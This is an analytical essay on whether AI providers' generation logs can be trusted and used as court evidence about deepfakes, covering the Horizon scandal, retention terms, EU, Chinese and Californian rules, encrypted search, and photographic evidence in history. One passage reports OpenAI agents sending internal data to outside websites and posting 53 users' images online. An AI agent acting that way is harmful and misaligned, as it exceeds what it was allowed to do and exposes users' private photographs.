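The Code requires signatories to sign and date metadata in a tamper-evident way, but it requires only that a log be "secure and privacy-preserving". A company could arguably meet the standard for logs with one that its own administrators could rewrite.

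### What Horizon showed about trusting a company's records

The British Post Office kept its branch accounts on a computer system called Horizon. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Law Gazette reports that between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, which turned out not to be working properly.

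A Merkle tree would not have protected sub-postmasters from faults in the Post Office's Horizon accounting software. If Horizon had calculated a false shortfall and hashed it at once, the Post Office could have proved that nobody had altered the false figure. The High Court found in 2019 that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could change branch accounts remotely, and tamper-evident records might have helped with that problem.

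The law made the records hard to challenge. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required proof that a computer was working properly before a criminal court could use its output. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, began consulting on a change in 1995, according to Computer Weekly. It concluded that the section served "no useful purpose", Law Gazette reports. Parliament repealed the section through a 1999 Act, a change the Post Office had supported. *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Ministry of Justice, 2025) explains that criminal courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't.

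A defendant could in principle produce that evidence. But Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that the subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find the faults. Jo Hamilton, one of those wrongly convicted, told Computer Weekly that the burden of proof should be on the prosecution.

A man accused of making an illegal image because a log entry names his account would face the same difficulty. The prosecution could rely on the presumption, and he would have to find a fault in a private system he had never seen. An unbroken chain of hashes might hurt his case if a judge took it as proof that the entry was accurate.

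*Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that the Post Office is still defending old computer records, opposing an appeal over convictions based on Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon. In the House of Lords, Lord Beamish said that Capture relied on floppy disks that became corrupted and that its program was wrong. *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026) records him saying that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending its position over Horizon. A subpostmaster or a person accused over a deepfake could not match that spending.

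The presumption applies in the criminal courts of England and Wales. Parliament repealed the civil equivalent of section 69 in 1995, and no presumption took its place (Mayer Brown, 2025). The government consulted on the criminal rule from January to April 2025.

On March 10, 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have removed the presumption that computer evidence is reliable. A court could then have admitted such evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, Baroness Levitt. Lord Arbuthnot had left a meeting with the impression that Levitt wanted to deal with the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. According to Parallel Parliament, he said that this left in place "the absurdity that computer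 evidence is held to be reliable".

Arbuthnot also read out comparisons from a letter by Levitt. In France, the party offering digital evidence must show that it is reliable and unaltered. In Germany, a system must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on its output. A provider's log with a well-run Merkle tree would do much to meet the French requirement that the evidence be unaltered, but meeting the German one would require testing the generator's logging and search software.

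The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee had no item on computer evidence at its meeting on June 12, 2026. While discussing the regulation of expert witnesses, it agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence was admissible (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). If the same limit applies to computer records, new rules might make companies disclose more about their systems, but only judges or Parliament could remove the presumption that computers work correctly.

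## How long logs are kept and what that costs in privacy

Tamper-proofing can't help with a record that the provider has deleted. Suppose a man generates a picture of his business partner taking cash from a drawer, keeps it for two years and then offers it as evidence in a lawsuit. The partner's lawyer asks the provider to search its log. If the provider keeps records for only 30 days, it deleted this one about 23 months earlier, and the search will find nothing, as it would for a real photograph.

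Short retention is a much bigger problem for courts than for journalists, because lawsuits often start long after the events. In England a person has six years to sue over a breach of contract, and the trial may come a year or more after that. Newsrooms move much faster. The rumor that Netanyahu was dead spread in mid-March 2026, so a 30-day log would have covered any video generated to support it.

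Keeping logs for a long time also harms privacy, because a ten-year log records what people asked a machine to make, including intimate pictures and pictures of their children. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company hold personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no fixed limit. People can also demand that a company erase their data. The regulation makes an exception for data needed for a legal claim, but a provider can rarely tell in advance which data will be needed.

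### What the providers promise

On consumer services, the user mostly decides how long a record lasts. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT saves a conversation until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Files may also be saved in a separate library, and deleting the conversation doesn't remove that copy, so a forger who deletes only the conversation may leave evidence behind. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* sets a default retention period of 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit. For Flow, its tool for making images and video, Google stores prompts, uploads and outputs until the user deletes them. Midjourney promises in its *Privacy Policy* to keep personal data only as long as necessary, but gives no specific period.

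AI providers usually keep business customers' logs for a short, fixed period. When other companies build OpenAI's models into their own apps through its programming interface (API), OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of that traffic for up to 30 days, including for generated images and speech. These logs may contain prompts and responses, but OpenAI doesn't promise that they include every output.

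Google Cloud may store a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if its software flags the activity as suspicious. A stored prompt shows what a user asked for, but it can't be matched to a disputed picture. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses only for models it designates as "Advanced AI", and it keeps those logs for up to 30 days. The models it lists are versions of Anthropic's Claude, which mainly produce text.

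| Service | What it keeps by default | How long | Shortest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | saved chats and files | until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | temporary chats, up to 30 days |
| Gemini Apps | chats, including generated content | 18 months | temporary chats, 72 hours |
| Google Flow | prompts, uploads, images and videos | until the user deletes them | deletion by the user |
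| ElevenLabs speech | text and audio | until the customer deletes them | zero retention, for Enterprise customers |
| ElevenLabs voice agents | transcripts and recordings | 2 years | zero days |
| OpenAI API, images and speech | abuse-monitoring logs | up to 30 days | zero retention, for approved customers |
| Google Cloud | prompts flagged as suspicious | up to 90 days | no logging, for approved customers |

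Under these terms, the person with the most reason to destroy a record can do so. Someone who makes a fake in ChatGPT can delete the chat and the library copy the same evening. OpenAI would then have to learn of the dispute within 30 days, before the record is gone, unless it had a security or legal reason to keep the data longer. On Gemini, the forger could use a temporary chat and wait three days for the record to be deleted. OpenAI's API customers can't shorten the 30 days without the company's approval, so their logs are harder to delete early.

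Some copies remain after a user deletes the original. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, and OpenAI's deletion policy excludes chats it has already de-identified. Deleting a generation at ElevenLabs immediately removes its audio and text from the database, but the company warns that debugging and moderation logs may still hold data. A provider might match a disputed file to one of these remaining copies, but they cover only some of what people make.

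Zero retention removes the provider's record. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it won't retain prompts or responses after processing a request. Its image and speech generators both qualify. ElevenLabs' equivalent mode keeps the text, the audio and the account's email address out of the logs. The customer may still have records, but they are of little help if the customer made the fake.

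Providers disagree about whether they need to retain customer data. Anthropic requires business customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, to accept 30 days of retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule but considered it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. OpenAI has instead developed software that scans content on the customer's own infrastructure, or under encryption keys the customer holds, and reports only the kind of misuse and its severity. That may be enough to stop an attack in progress, but it leaves OpenAI with nothing to compare with a disputed picture.

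Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires the company to report them and to preserve what it reports for a year.

Even a full 30-day log provides little coverage when most disputes reach the provider after the records are deleted. The earlier example assumed that 40% of synthetic clips had a searchable record. If those records lasted 30 days and a quarter of disputes reached the provider in time, coverage would fall to 10%, and a search that found nothing would be almost useless as evidence.

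### A deleted record looks like no record

Enterprise administrators can retrieve their workspace's files through a special OpenAI interface. If they request a deleted file, they may get an error that the file was not found in the workspace, and they might well get the same error if they mistyped the file's ID. A provider that searches its log on a newspaper's behalf could leave the same ambiguity, since "no match" could mean that the system never made the picture or that the user who made it has since deleted it.

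The provider could remove much of this doubt by reporting what share of its records from the relevant period survives. In the earlier example of an accusation against one named system, an empty search lowered the probability from 50% to about 9%, assuming the provider had kept every record. If only 70% of the records survive, the probability falls only to 27%, and if 30% survive, it falls only to 42%.

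The hash tree described in the previous section could supply the count, because a provider can erase a picture and still keep its hash. Even an accurate count would make the search look more reliable than it is, because people who make fakes to deceive probably delete them more often than people who make harmless pictures.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output so that software can detect it. According to the European Commission, the requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, with a transitional period until December 2 for systems already on the market. Providers can comply without keeping logs. The December 2025 first draft of the Commission's Code of Practice called for fingerprinting or logging where necessary. The final version of June 2026 made both optional supplements to signed metadata and watermarks, and added that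 neither fingerprinting nor logging is sufficient alone.

A signatory to the European Commission's Code that keeps a log must let users control what goes into it and how long it stays there, and must delete the log securely once it has served its purpose. The Code doesn't define that purpose for a particular record. If the purpose is to tell people whether a picture came from the system, the record is needed for as long as copies of the picture circulate, and a provider could argue for keeping a fingerprint for decades. A regulator could fairly reply that the possibility of a future question would justify keeping anything.

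The Code also requires logging to be compatible with the protection of journalists' sources. A reporter might use a generator to disguise a source's voice, and a stored copy would then link the reporter's account to the disguised recording. The reporter's newspaper might also want providers to keep logs for ten years, so that it can check whether other people's pictures are synthetic.

China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, require providers to put visible or audible labels on many kinds of synthetic content. A provider may supply an unlabeled version if a user asks for one and accepts responsibility for labeling it. The provider must then keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months.

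A provider could comply with the rule for unlabeled content by keeping a list of recipients and no pictures. The list would help police question a suspect, but it wouldn't help anyone match a disputed file. A log under the EU Code would hold the picture or its fingerprint, but not the prompt. If a fake surfaced more than six months after it was generated, there might be no record of it under either set of rules.

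California's AI Transparency Act has applied since August 2, 2026 to generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users. It requires a free public detection tool and a hidden disclosure in each image, video or audio file, giving the provider, the system, the time and a unique identifier. It doesn't require a log, but a provider that kept one could use the identifier to find a file's entry without searching by fingerprint, as long as the hidden disclosure survived. The tool may not reveal personal information about the file's maker, so finding out who requested the file would still need legal process.

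### When a court stops deletion

A court can override a provider's retention policy. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. They feared that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete their chats.

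The order covered API traffic and consumer chats that users had deleted. OpenAI told its users that the order did not cover enterprise or zero-retention customers. The duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI kept some of the data from April to September that it had already set aside. The order couldn't recover data already erased under OpenAI's 30-day deletion window, so it reached back only about a month.

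In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, so the oldest were almost three years old at the time of the order. Consumer logs can therefore still be available as evidence in a slow lawsuit, provided the user hasn't deleted them.

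OpenAI objected that nearly all the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Software can remove names and email addresses, but it can't make a conversation about someone's divorce impersonal without destroying its content. Searching the logs for one disputed picture intrudes far less on privacy, because the company only needs to hand over the few entries that resemble the picture.

Preserving records in time is harder. A court that knows which account made a fake can order that account's data preserved. Before anyone has searched the logs, though, nobody knows which account made it, or perhaps even which provider's tool was used, so a judge who wanted to be sure of keeping the evidence would have to order everyone's records preserved, as Wang did.

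### The 53 cases of posted images

Any data a provider keeps can leak. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in 53 instances, images people had put into ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites at unlisted links. Hosting companies had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to have the rest removed.

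*OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose what the images showed, and that it was unclear whether 53 cases meant 53 images or 53 people with several images each. The images had passed through a filter meant to break the link to their owner. Such a filter can remove an account name, but anyone who knows the person in a photograph can still recognize their face.

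The Brussels Times reports that the users agreed to have their data used for training, while Mills reports that they had not opted out, which is a much weaker kind of agreement because many people never look at the setting. OpenAI excludes business data from training by default.

These images came from training and testing systems, not from a log kept for checking disputed files, but a log with copies of uploads would be another place from which the same family photographs could leak. This is a reason to record only whether there was an upload, even though storing every upload would be a fuller remedy for edited photographs. If an agent had posted 53 PDQ fingerprints instead of the images, the leak would have been 1,696 bytes of code that no casual visitor could read.

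### When a product closes or a company is sold

OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026 and the video API on September 24. According to OpenAI's documentation, API customers had 48 hours to download each video, followed by 30 days of retention for abuse monitoring. The record of a video made on the last day would therefore have expired around October 26. If that video turns up in a 2027 lawsuit, OpenAI will probably have nothing to search. The internal search OpenAI built for the app works only if the company keeps the index, and it no longer has to police abuse of the app.

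The EU Code's rules for closure were written mainly for watermarks. A signatory that stops offering its own detection tool without a replacement, for instance because it is going out of business, must make the tool available to the authorities that supervise the market. That is enough for a watermark, because the signal is in the file. But a tool that searches a log is useless without the log, which the Code requires signatories to delete after use. A provider could meet both duties by handing over only fingerprints and dates.

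Bankruptcy can transfer a provider's logs to a new owner. Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to the sale of users' chats. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. According to the company's announcement, user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

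That exception protects children's privacy but could also destroy evidence. Character.AI had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, and in such a case the logs are the best record of what the chatbot told the child. A family that has already sued can ask a court to preserve the logs, but a family has no reason to ask if it hasn't yet seen the messages.

A buyer that receives the provider's logs may not also get the engineers who can explain them. An examiner could still check an entry against any hashes the provider published before the sale. If the provider published no hash for an entry, the buyer is one more party that could have changed it.

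### Keeping less for longer

A provider could keep records for years if it stored less in them. Keeping only a fingerprint of each image, without a copy, would take the least space. At 30 million images a day, PDQ fingerprints would take up about 350 gigabytes a year, or 3.5 terabytes over a decade, while small copies of the same images would need more than 2,000 terabytes.

Nobody can judge a match from codes alone, so keeping only the codes would let more false matches through. The number of chance matches would also grow with the log. With ideal 64-bit codes and a cutoff of six differing bits, a search of one year of records would produce about 0.05 chance matches on average, and a search of ten years about 0.5. The provider can avoid some of these by ignoring every record made after the first known copy of the disputed file.

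Fingerprints also carry some privacy risk. Singhi and colleagues warn that a leaked fingerprint may let someone partly reconstruct the prompt behind the image. Anyone who holds the list of fingerprints can test whether a particular picture came from the service.

As a compromise, providers could keep small copies for perhaps 90 days, when newsrooms are most likely to ask about an item, and fingerprints for years after that. Reviewers could check early disputes against the copies, and a fingerprint match could still give them a lead in later ones.

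Providers could also store the account separately from the output. One database would hold the fingerprint and the time, another would hold the account, and a random number would link them until the provider deleted it. The log could then still show that the system made a file on a certain date, which is most of what debunking needs, but not who asked for it. Deleting the link would also make it harder to expose a planted record, so it would be worth keeping the link at least as long as the copies, and a note of whether there was an upload as long as the fingerprint.

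### Searching a log that nobody can read

Singhi and colleagues propose a registry that outsiders can search although nobody, not even the company that filled it, can read it alone. It works as follows:

1. Several parties, such as a provider and a regulator, combine their keys into one shared key. Anyone can encrypt with it, but decrypting takes an agreed number of the parties acting together.
2. When the generator makes a picture, the provider computes the 96-bit DinoHash code, encrypts each bit separately and adds the result to the registry.
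3. A newspaper computes the code of a disputed picture on its own computer, encrypts it with the shared key and submits it.
4. A server compares the encrypted code with every encrypted record and combines the results into one encrypted bit, which is 1 if any record was close enough.
5. The key holders decrypt that one bit together.

The comparison in step 4 depends on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and get a result that, once decrypted, is the same as if the numbers had been unencrypted. The server computes the Hamming distance between two encrypted codes and tests it against a cutoff, for example 8 of the 96 bits. The distance and the test result stay encrypted too, so the server cannot read the codes or the answer.

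Searching this way is slow. One comparison took 1.3 seconds on a laptop using four cores and 0.137 seconds on a server with 56 virtual processors, so a search of 1,000 records took more than 100 seconds. At the server's rate, searching 10 billion records would take 43 years, or about an hour on 380,000 such servers. Searching a single day's 30 million images would take one server 48 days. Ordinary databases use an index to skip most records, but skipping records here would reveal something about the query. Singhi and colleagues point out that untrusted machines could share the work, because none of them can read the data, but they concede that the design may not be practical at large scale.

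A "yes" from the registry comes without a date, an account or a picture, so the newspaper couldn't tell a true match from a chance one, a fabricated scene from a retouched photograph, or an entry older than the event from one planted afterward. DinoHash, the underlying code, also missed most altered copies in the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues. To allow some review, the parties could store an encrypted copy of each image and agree to open it together when a match is very close. This would make the registry much more useful as evidence and would expose only the picture already in dispute.

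Singhi and colleagues also sketch a variant that splits each fingerprint into pieces and gives one piece to each of several organizations, which run the comparison jointly. No piece reveals anything alone. Users have to trust the organizations not to pool their pieces, but such systems generally run faster than calculation on encrypted data. A match returns the record's position in the database, which could be used to look up a date if somebody kept one.

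The organizations can also prove to the public that they reported the result correctly, without showing the data. A match is fairly easy to prove because the proof concerns one record, but proving that a search found nothing takes much more computation because the proof has to cover every record. Singhi and colleagues argue that a match is the result most worth proving. That is reasonable for a newsroom trying to debunk a fake, but a person whose genuine recording is under attack would need proof that the search found nothing.

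## How courts came to accept photographs as evidence

Few courts have dealt with a provider's log, so a judge deciding how far to trust one would probably look for a precedent, and photographs are the obvious candidate. In the nineteenth century, much of the public believed photographs were accurate, though photographers knew several ways to fake them.

*The Legal Relations of Photographs* (1869), an article in the American Law Register signed only J. A. J., shows how much some lawyers trusted cameras. J. A. J. considered whether a photograph was hearsay, a secondhand report of what somebody else said, and decided that it was better evidence than hearsay because a camera can't lie on purpose and its picture doesn't change into a different one, as a memory may. J. A. J. also predicted that cities would one day have cameras over their streets and use the pictures in court against rioters.

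### A forged land grant

*Luco et al. v. United States*, a U.S. Supreme Court case from the December 1859 term, was a dispute over about 270,000 acres of California. The Lucos had bought the land, for a stated $15,000, from José de la Rosa. He claimed that Pio Pico, the last Mexican governor, had granted it to him in December 1845, the year before American forces occupied California. De la Rosa had made a poor living in Sonoma by mending clothes and tinware, among other jobs, and the grant did not surface until 1853. The U.S. government called the documents forgeries.

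A photographer named Vance copied the documents for the government. One sheet showed the disputed signature with Pico's signatures from the month of the alleged grant. Another showed genuine impressions of the government seal grouped around the disputed impression, and the government's lawyer pointed out more than twenty differences.

The Lucos' lawyers objected to the handwriting experts, arguing that the government should have called Pico first. They blamed the differences in the seal on the soot and grease that clerks used as ink and on the unsteadiness of stamping by hand. The report of the case records no objection to the photographs. The originals had been in evidence in the lower court, so the Lucos could have exposed a bad copy by comparing it with the original.

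The justices themselves compared the signatures in the photographs and concluded that Pico's signature and the seal were both forged. They also relied on the Mexican archives, which had no record of the grant. The government's lawyer explained that the files for December 1845 were numbered consecutively and none was missing, so there could never have been a file for de la Rosa. The Court also announced a general rule that American courts should not accept a land grant from the old government as genuine unless it appeared in the registers or the archives, and that the memories of former officials could not make up for a missing record.

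In this case, finding nothing in the Mexican archives counted against the document, whereas finding nothing in a generator's log counts slightly in favor of a photograph. How much an empty search counts depends on how complete the records are. The Mexican archives were nearly complete for the month in question, and the government's lawyer stressed that both parties could search them. The logs of today's AI providers are neither nearly complete nor searchable by both parties.

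### Spirit photographs

William H. Mumler sold portraits in which a faint second figure appeared near the sitter, and claimed the figures were the dead. The historian Peter Manseau recounts in BackStory's *Segment from Haunted Histories* that the mayor of New York put a marshal on the case. The marshal sat for Mumler under a false name, then arrested him for fraud. At the preliminary hearing in 1869, a police justice named Dowling had to decide whether the evidence was strong enough to send Mumler toward trial. Testimony and arguments lasted seven days, according to the American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery*.

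Hull described the expert evidence that year in *New York Correspondence*, a letter to a photographers' magazine. He thought Mumler a fraud and the decision absurd, so his account is not neutral. He wrote that the justice had refused to let the prosecution seize Mumler's equipment, so the prosecution could only try to prove that ordinary photographers could produce the same effect undetected by a careful observer.

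Photographers could add a figure to a portrait without being caught. Oscar Mason copied a figure onto a small piece of mica and pinned it inside the camera, so that its image fell on the sensitive plate along with the sitter's. He took the mica out when he removed the plate. Mason fooled about six people this way, including one who understood photography, and another photographer, Abraham Bogardus, fooled the showman P. T. Barnum. All of them knew that a trick was coming and watched the whole process. Hull also found faults in Mumler's pictures. In one, the shadow on the ghost's face was on the opposite side from the shadow on the sitter's, the kind of inconsistency that Hany Farid looked for in the White House window video.

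Dowling released Mumler anyway. He was "morally convinced" that Mumler had used trickery, but the prosecution had not proved how Mumler made his pictures. National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'* calls this an acquittal, though the case never reached a jury. The article adds that some people took the result as proof that the spirits were real, while others learned from the hearing that photography could be used to deceive.

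Dowling's decision concerned a charge of fraud, so it set no rule about when a court may use a photograph as evidence. But the case shows that a challenger may be able to prove that a photograph could have been faked without proving how it was made. The experts showed that pictures like Mumler's could be faked, but without his equipment they couldn't show how he had made his own.

### Two criminal convictions

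Five years later, the defense in *Udderzook v. Commonwealth* (1874), a murder case before the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, contested the use of a photograph. Winfield Scott Goss, who had insured his life for $25,000, was last seen at his shop near Baltimore in February 1872. The shop burned down, and people assumed a body found in the fire was his. His brother-in-law, William Udderzook, helped press the insurance claims. In July 1873 a dismembered body was found in a Pennsylvania wood. Udderzook had recently been traveling with a man who called himself Wilson. The prosecution argued that Wilson was Goss, and that Udderzook had killed him after the two defrauded the insurers together.

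The prosecution showed a photograph of Goss to a witness who had known Wilson but, as far as he knew, had never seen Goss. The defense objected mainly to using the picture to prove that Goss and Wilson were the same man. The prosecution had shown where the photograph came from through the photographer and a man named Langley, who appeared on the same plate. It had called no expert to testify that photography was reliable.

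The court took judicial notice of photography, meaning that it accepted photography as too well known to require proof. Chief Justice Agnew noted that the public had known the daguerreotype since 1839 and that nearly everyone accepted photographs as correct likenesses. He reasoned that if a painted portrait could help identify a man, a photograph could too, and that the jury should decide how much weight to give it. The court upheld the conviction, noting that letters in Goss's handwriting and a ring of his that Wilson had worn would have proved that the two were the same man even without the photograph.

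New York's highest court reached a similar result in *Cowley v. People* (1881). A jury had convicted the secretary of the Shepherd's Fold, a children's charity, of willfully neglecting a boy named Louis by underfeeding him in the home the secretary ran. The prosecution offered a picture of Louis from before he entered the home and others taken about two weeks after he left it for a hospital. The defense objected without giving a reason, so the judges considered every ground for objection they could think of.

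The photographer called the hospital pictures exact likenesses, and three medical witnesses found them correct or nearly so, though one of them, the hospital's house physician, said they made Louis look less emaciated than he had been. Chief Judge Folger accepted that a bungling photographer might produce a poor likeness, but he reasoned that a witness who describes a boy in words may also be wrong. He considered a photograph confirmed by the witness to be the same description "in another mode of signs", and the jury could still disbelieve it.

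### The photograph as a witness's illustration

Folger's reasoning contains the first general solution, which lawyers call the pictorial testimony or illustration theory. A witness who knows the scene testifies that the photograph is a fair and accurate picture of it. The photograph illustrates the testimony, as a map or drawing would, and in strict theory it proves nothing beyond what the witness has said.

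The witness does not need to have taken the picture. The Pennsylvania Superior Court (1909) rejected the argument that the photographer had to testify, because the wife of the man in the photograph knew both him and the picture well. Mnookin explains in *Photographic Evidence*, a set of university course notes, that anyone familiar with what the image shows can vouch for it.

*Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026) draws on Jennifer Mnookin's 1998 history, *The Image of Truth*, to explain why courts came to treat photographs like diagrams. Judges worried that jurors might defer to a picture that seemed unquestionably accurate instead of deciding the facts themselves. They were also reluctant to accept evidence that could stand as proof without a witness, and they already had rules for diagrams that they could extend to photographs.

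Some judges were less hesitant. The magazine Cabinet quotes James Jackson, Georgia's chief justice, who in 1882 allowed a jury to see a photograph of a murdered man's slashed throat. Jackson thought the photograph would be more accurate than anyone's memory and asked why "this dumb witness" should not show the truth.

Cheng, an evidence scholar at Vanderbilt University, thinks the illustration theory got things backwards and that jurors believed the witness because of the photograph far more than the reverse. That criticism is persuasive for ordinary photographs of the time, which were hard to fake well. The theory still gave the other party a person who had seen the thing in the picture and whom a lawyer could cross-examine about it.

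### Pictures that nobody could vouch for

The illustration theory fails when no one has seen what the picture shows. X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895, raised this problem. A surgeon could not truthfully testify that an X-ray looked just like the broken bone inside a patient's leg, since the surgeon had never seen that bone. The party offering the X-ray instead had to prove that such machines show bones accurately, that this one was working, and that a competent operator had used it on this patient.

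Unattended cameras made the same problem common. If a thief breaks into an empty shop at night, the camera may hold the only record of what happened. Cheng explains that courts responded with the "silent witness" theory, under which a recording can be evidence in its own right if the process that made it was reliable enough. The shop's owner might testify about when the camera was installed, whether its clock was right, and how the recording got from the camera to the courtroom. The jury may then rely on the recording for facts that no witness can supply, such as what the thief looked like. A lawyer with a suitable eyewitness can still use the older theory.

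Courts came to accept digital photographs in much the same way, but faster. National Law Review's *Artificial Doubt* (2025) recounts that in 2004 the Connecticut Supreme Court wanted expert testimony on the process behind some computer-generated images in a forensic comparison. By the 2010s courts routinely accepted digital photographs unless someone specifically alleged tampering.

### How far a log entry resembles a photograph

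Nobody at a provider watches 30 million pictures a day being made. An engineer can testify to how the system records its outputs, but not to having seen it record a particular one. The customer did see the picture, but is often unknown or is the person suspected of faking it. A log entry therefore can't be admitted as an illustration of a witness's testimony. Like surveillance footage, it has to be admitted through evidence that the process that produced it works. In the US, Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9) already provides for such evidence.

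The resemblance is weaker in what the jury sees. Jurors can see a man at the till in a shop's footage, but a log entry is a line of data that is relevant only if a search has correctly matched it to the disputed file. The provider must therefore prove both the recording process and the matching process, and the matching depends on a cutoff that the provider chose.

If the log held full copies, jurors could compare the pictures themselves, as the U.S. Supreme Court did with Pico's signatures, but they couldn't do this with fingerprints alone. *Cowley v. People* cites an earlier New York case, *Hynes v. McDermott*, in which the court refused to allow a comparison between genuine handwriting and a photograph of a document that nobody had brought to court, partly because there was too little evidence that the photograph was accurate. Fingerprints could face a similar objection, since a fingerprint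 preserves far less of a picture than a photograph does of a signature.

The most important difference is who can repeat the process. Anyone could buy a camera, and New York had enough independent photographers that the prosecution could ask several to imitate Mumler. An outside expert today can generate pictures with a provider's system and test any public fingerprinting method, but can't run the provider's search, count its false matches or look for planted records unless the provider cooperates or a court compels it to.

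Somebody who disputes a log entry is in a similar position to Mumler's prosecutors. If a provider reports that its system produced a recording that a woman says she made on her phone, her expert can show that a rival could have planted the entry, but any evidence that one did is in the provider's records. Dowling released Mumler because the prosecutors, who had the burden of proof, lacked access to the equipment. If a court expects the woman to disprove the log entry, as the English courts in effect expected subpostmasters to disprove Horizon, she would lose for the same reason.

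Courts routinely accept footage from shop cameras, which are also private systems, but an expert can buy the same model of camera and test it, and the people in the footage usually know whether they were there. The woman knows her recording is genuine but knows nothing about how a company she has never dealt with came to have a record of it.

The public had known photography for 35 years when the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania took judicial notice of it. OpenAI closed its Sora app within a year of launching it, and the public never saw the app's internal search at work. So no court could fairly treat the accuracy of such searches as common knowledge.

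### Whether courts can adapt again

Cheng argues that courts need no new rules for deepfakes. People judge evidence partly by how often that kind of thing is fake. They accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare, but question oral testimony because lying is easy. Printed letterhead once deserved more trust than handwriting because printing was expensive, but cheap color printers reversed that. If convincing fake videos become common, jurors will trust video less, and parties will go back to supporting it with witnesses, as they did with early photographs. Technical safeguards, such as cryptographic marks that a phone adds when it takes a picture, might restore some trust.

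The history supports this argument. The judges in Pennsylvania and New York compared photographs with painted portraits and left juries to weigh them against the other evidence. Cheng concedes that jurors may misjudge deepfakes until they become familiar with them, but he replies that jurors also overrate eyewitness identifications, and that cross-examination and expert testimony are usually enough to correct such errors.

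Courts have sometimes written special rules for evidence that ordinary methods handled badly. The U.S. Supreme Court made one for California land grants after a case in which it examined the testimony of 120 witnesses and found much of it false. Cheng notes that in 2011 New Jersey's highest court ordered special jury instructions on eyewitness identification and set up a hearing at which a judge screens such evidence.

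General skepticism also affects genuine recordings. If jurors who once assumed that 1% of disputed videos were fake now assume that 30% are, someone with a genuine video starts out facing a 30% suspicion. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a log search that finds no match would reduce that suspicion only to about 22%. A witness who was there could reduce it much further, but no such witness is available for footage from an unattended camera or a recording whose maker has died.

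The stronger reply to the optimists is that nineteenth-century courts could use flexible rules because each party could find a photographer to examine the other's pictures. Cheng bases his account of proof on trust and worries about jurors who don't trust the same sources. That worry would apply directly to a provider's log, since a juror who distrusts the company has little reason to believe its record, and no second company can confirm it.

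A court could still arrange a test closer to Mason's and Bogardus's demonstrations. The opponent's expert would prepare a batch of files that mixes known outputs of the system, altered in ordinary ways, with photographs the expert took personally. The provider's staff would search the log for every file without knowing which was which, and the expert would count the misses and false matches. This would test the search on the kind of file in dispute, but it would not reveal whether somebody had planted the disputed log entry.

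## How present evidence rules would treat a provider's log

A blind test could persuade a judge that a provider's search works, but a lawyer who wants jurors to see a match must still satisfy the rules of evidence. Take the man from an earlier example, who generated a picture of his business partner taking cash from a drawer and offered it in a lawsuit two years later. Call him Reed and the partner Cole. Suppose that this time the provider kept its record and sends Cole's lawyer two documents:

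- The stored record holds a copy of the picture, the time the system made it, the account number and a note that the request included no upload.
- The search report, which an employee wrote for the lawsuit, gives a similarity score for Reed's picture and the stored copy, and the employee's conclusion that they are the same picture.

In a US federal court, Cole should be able to get the stored record admitted fairly easily under the Federal Rules of Evidence, because the provider's computers made it before the dispute over the picture began. The search report would be harder to admit, because an employee formed a judgment for the case using a tool that nobody outside the company can test.

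### Relevance

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. A match easily meets this test. An empty search meets it too, since in the earlier worked example it lowered the probability that a clip was synthetic from 50% to 39%. But Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as evidence. If Reed offered an empty search from some other provider, Cole could argue that jurors would take "the company found nothing" to mean "the picture is real", and this would be a good argument if nobody could estimate the log's coverage.

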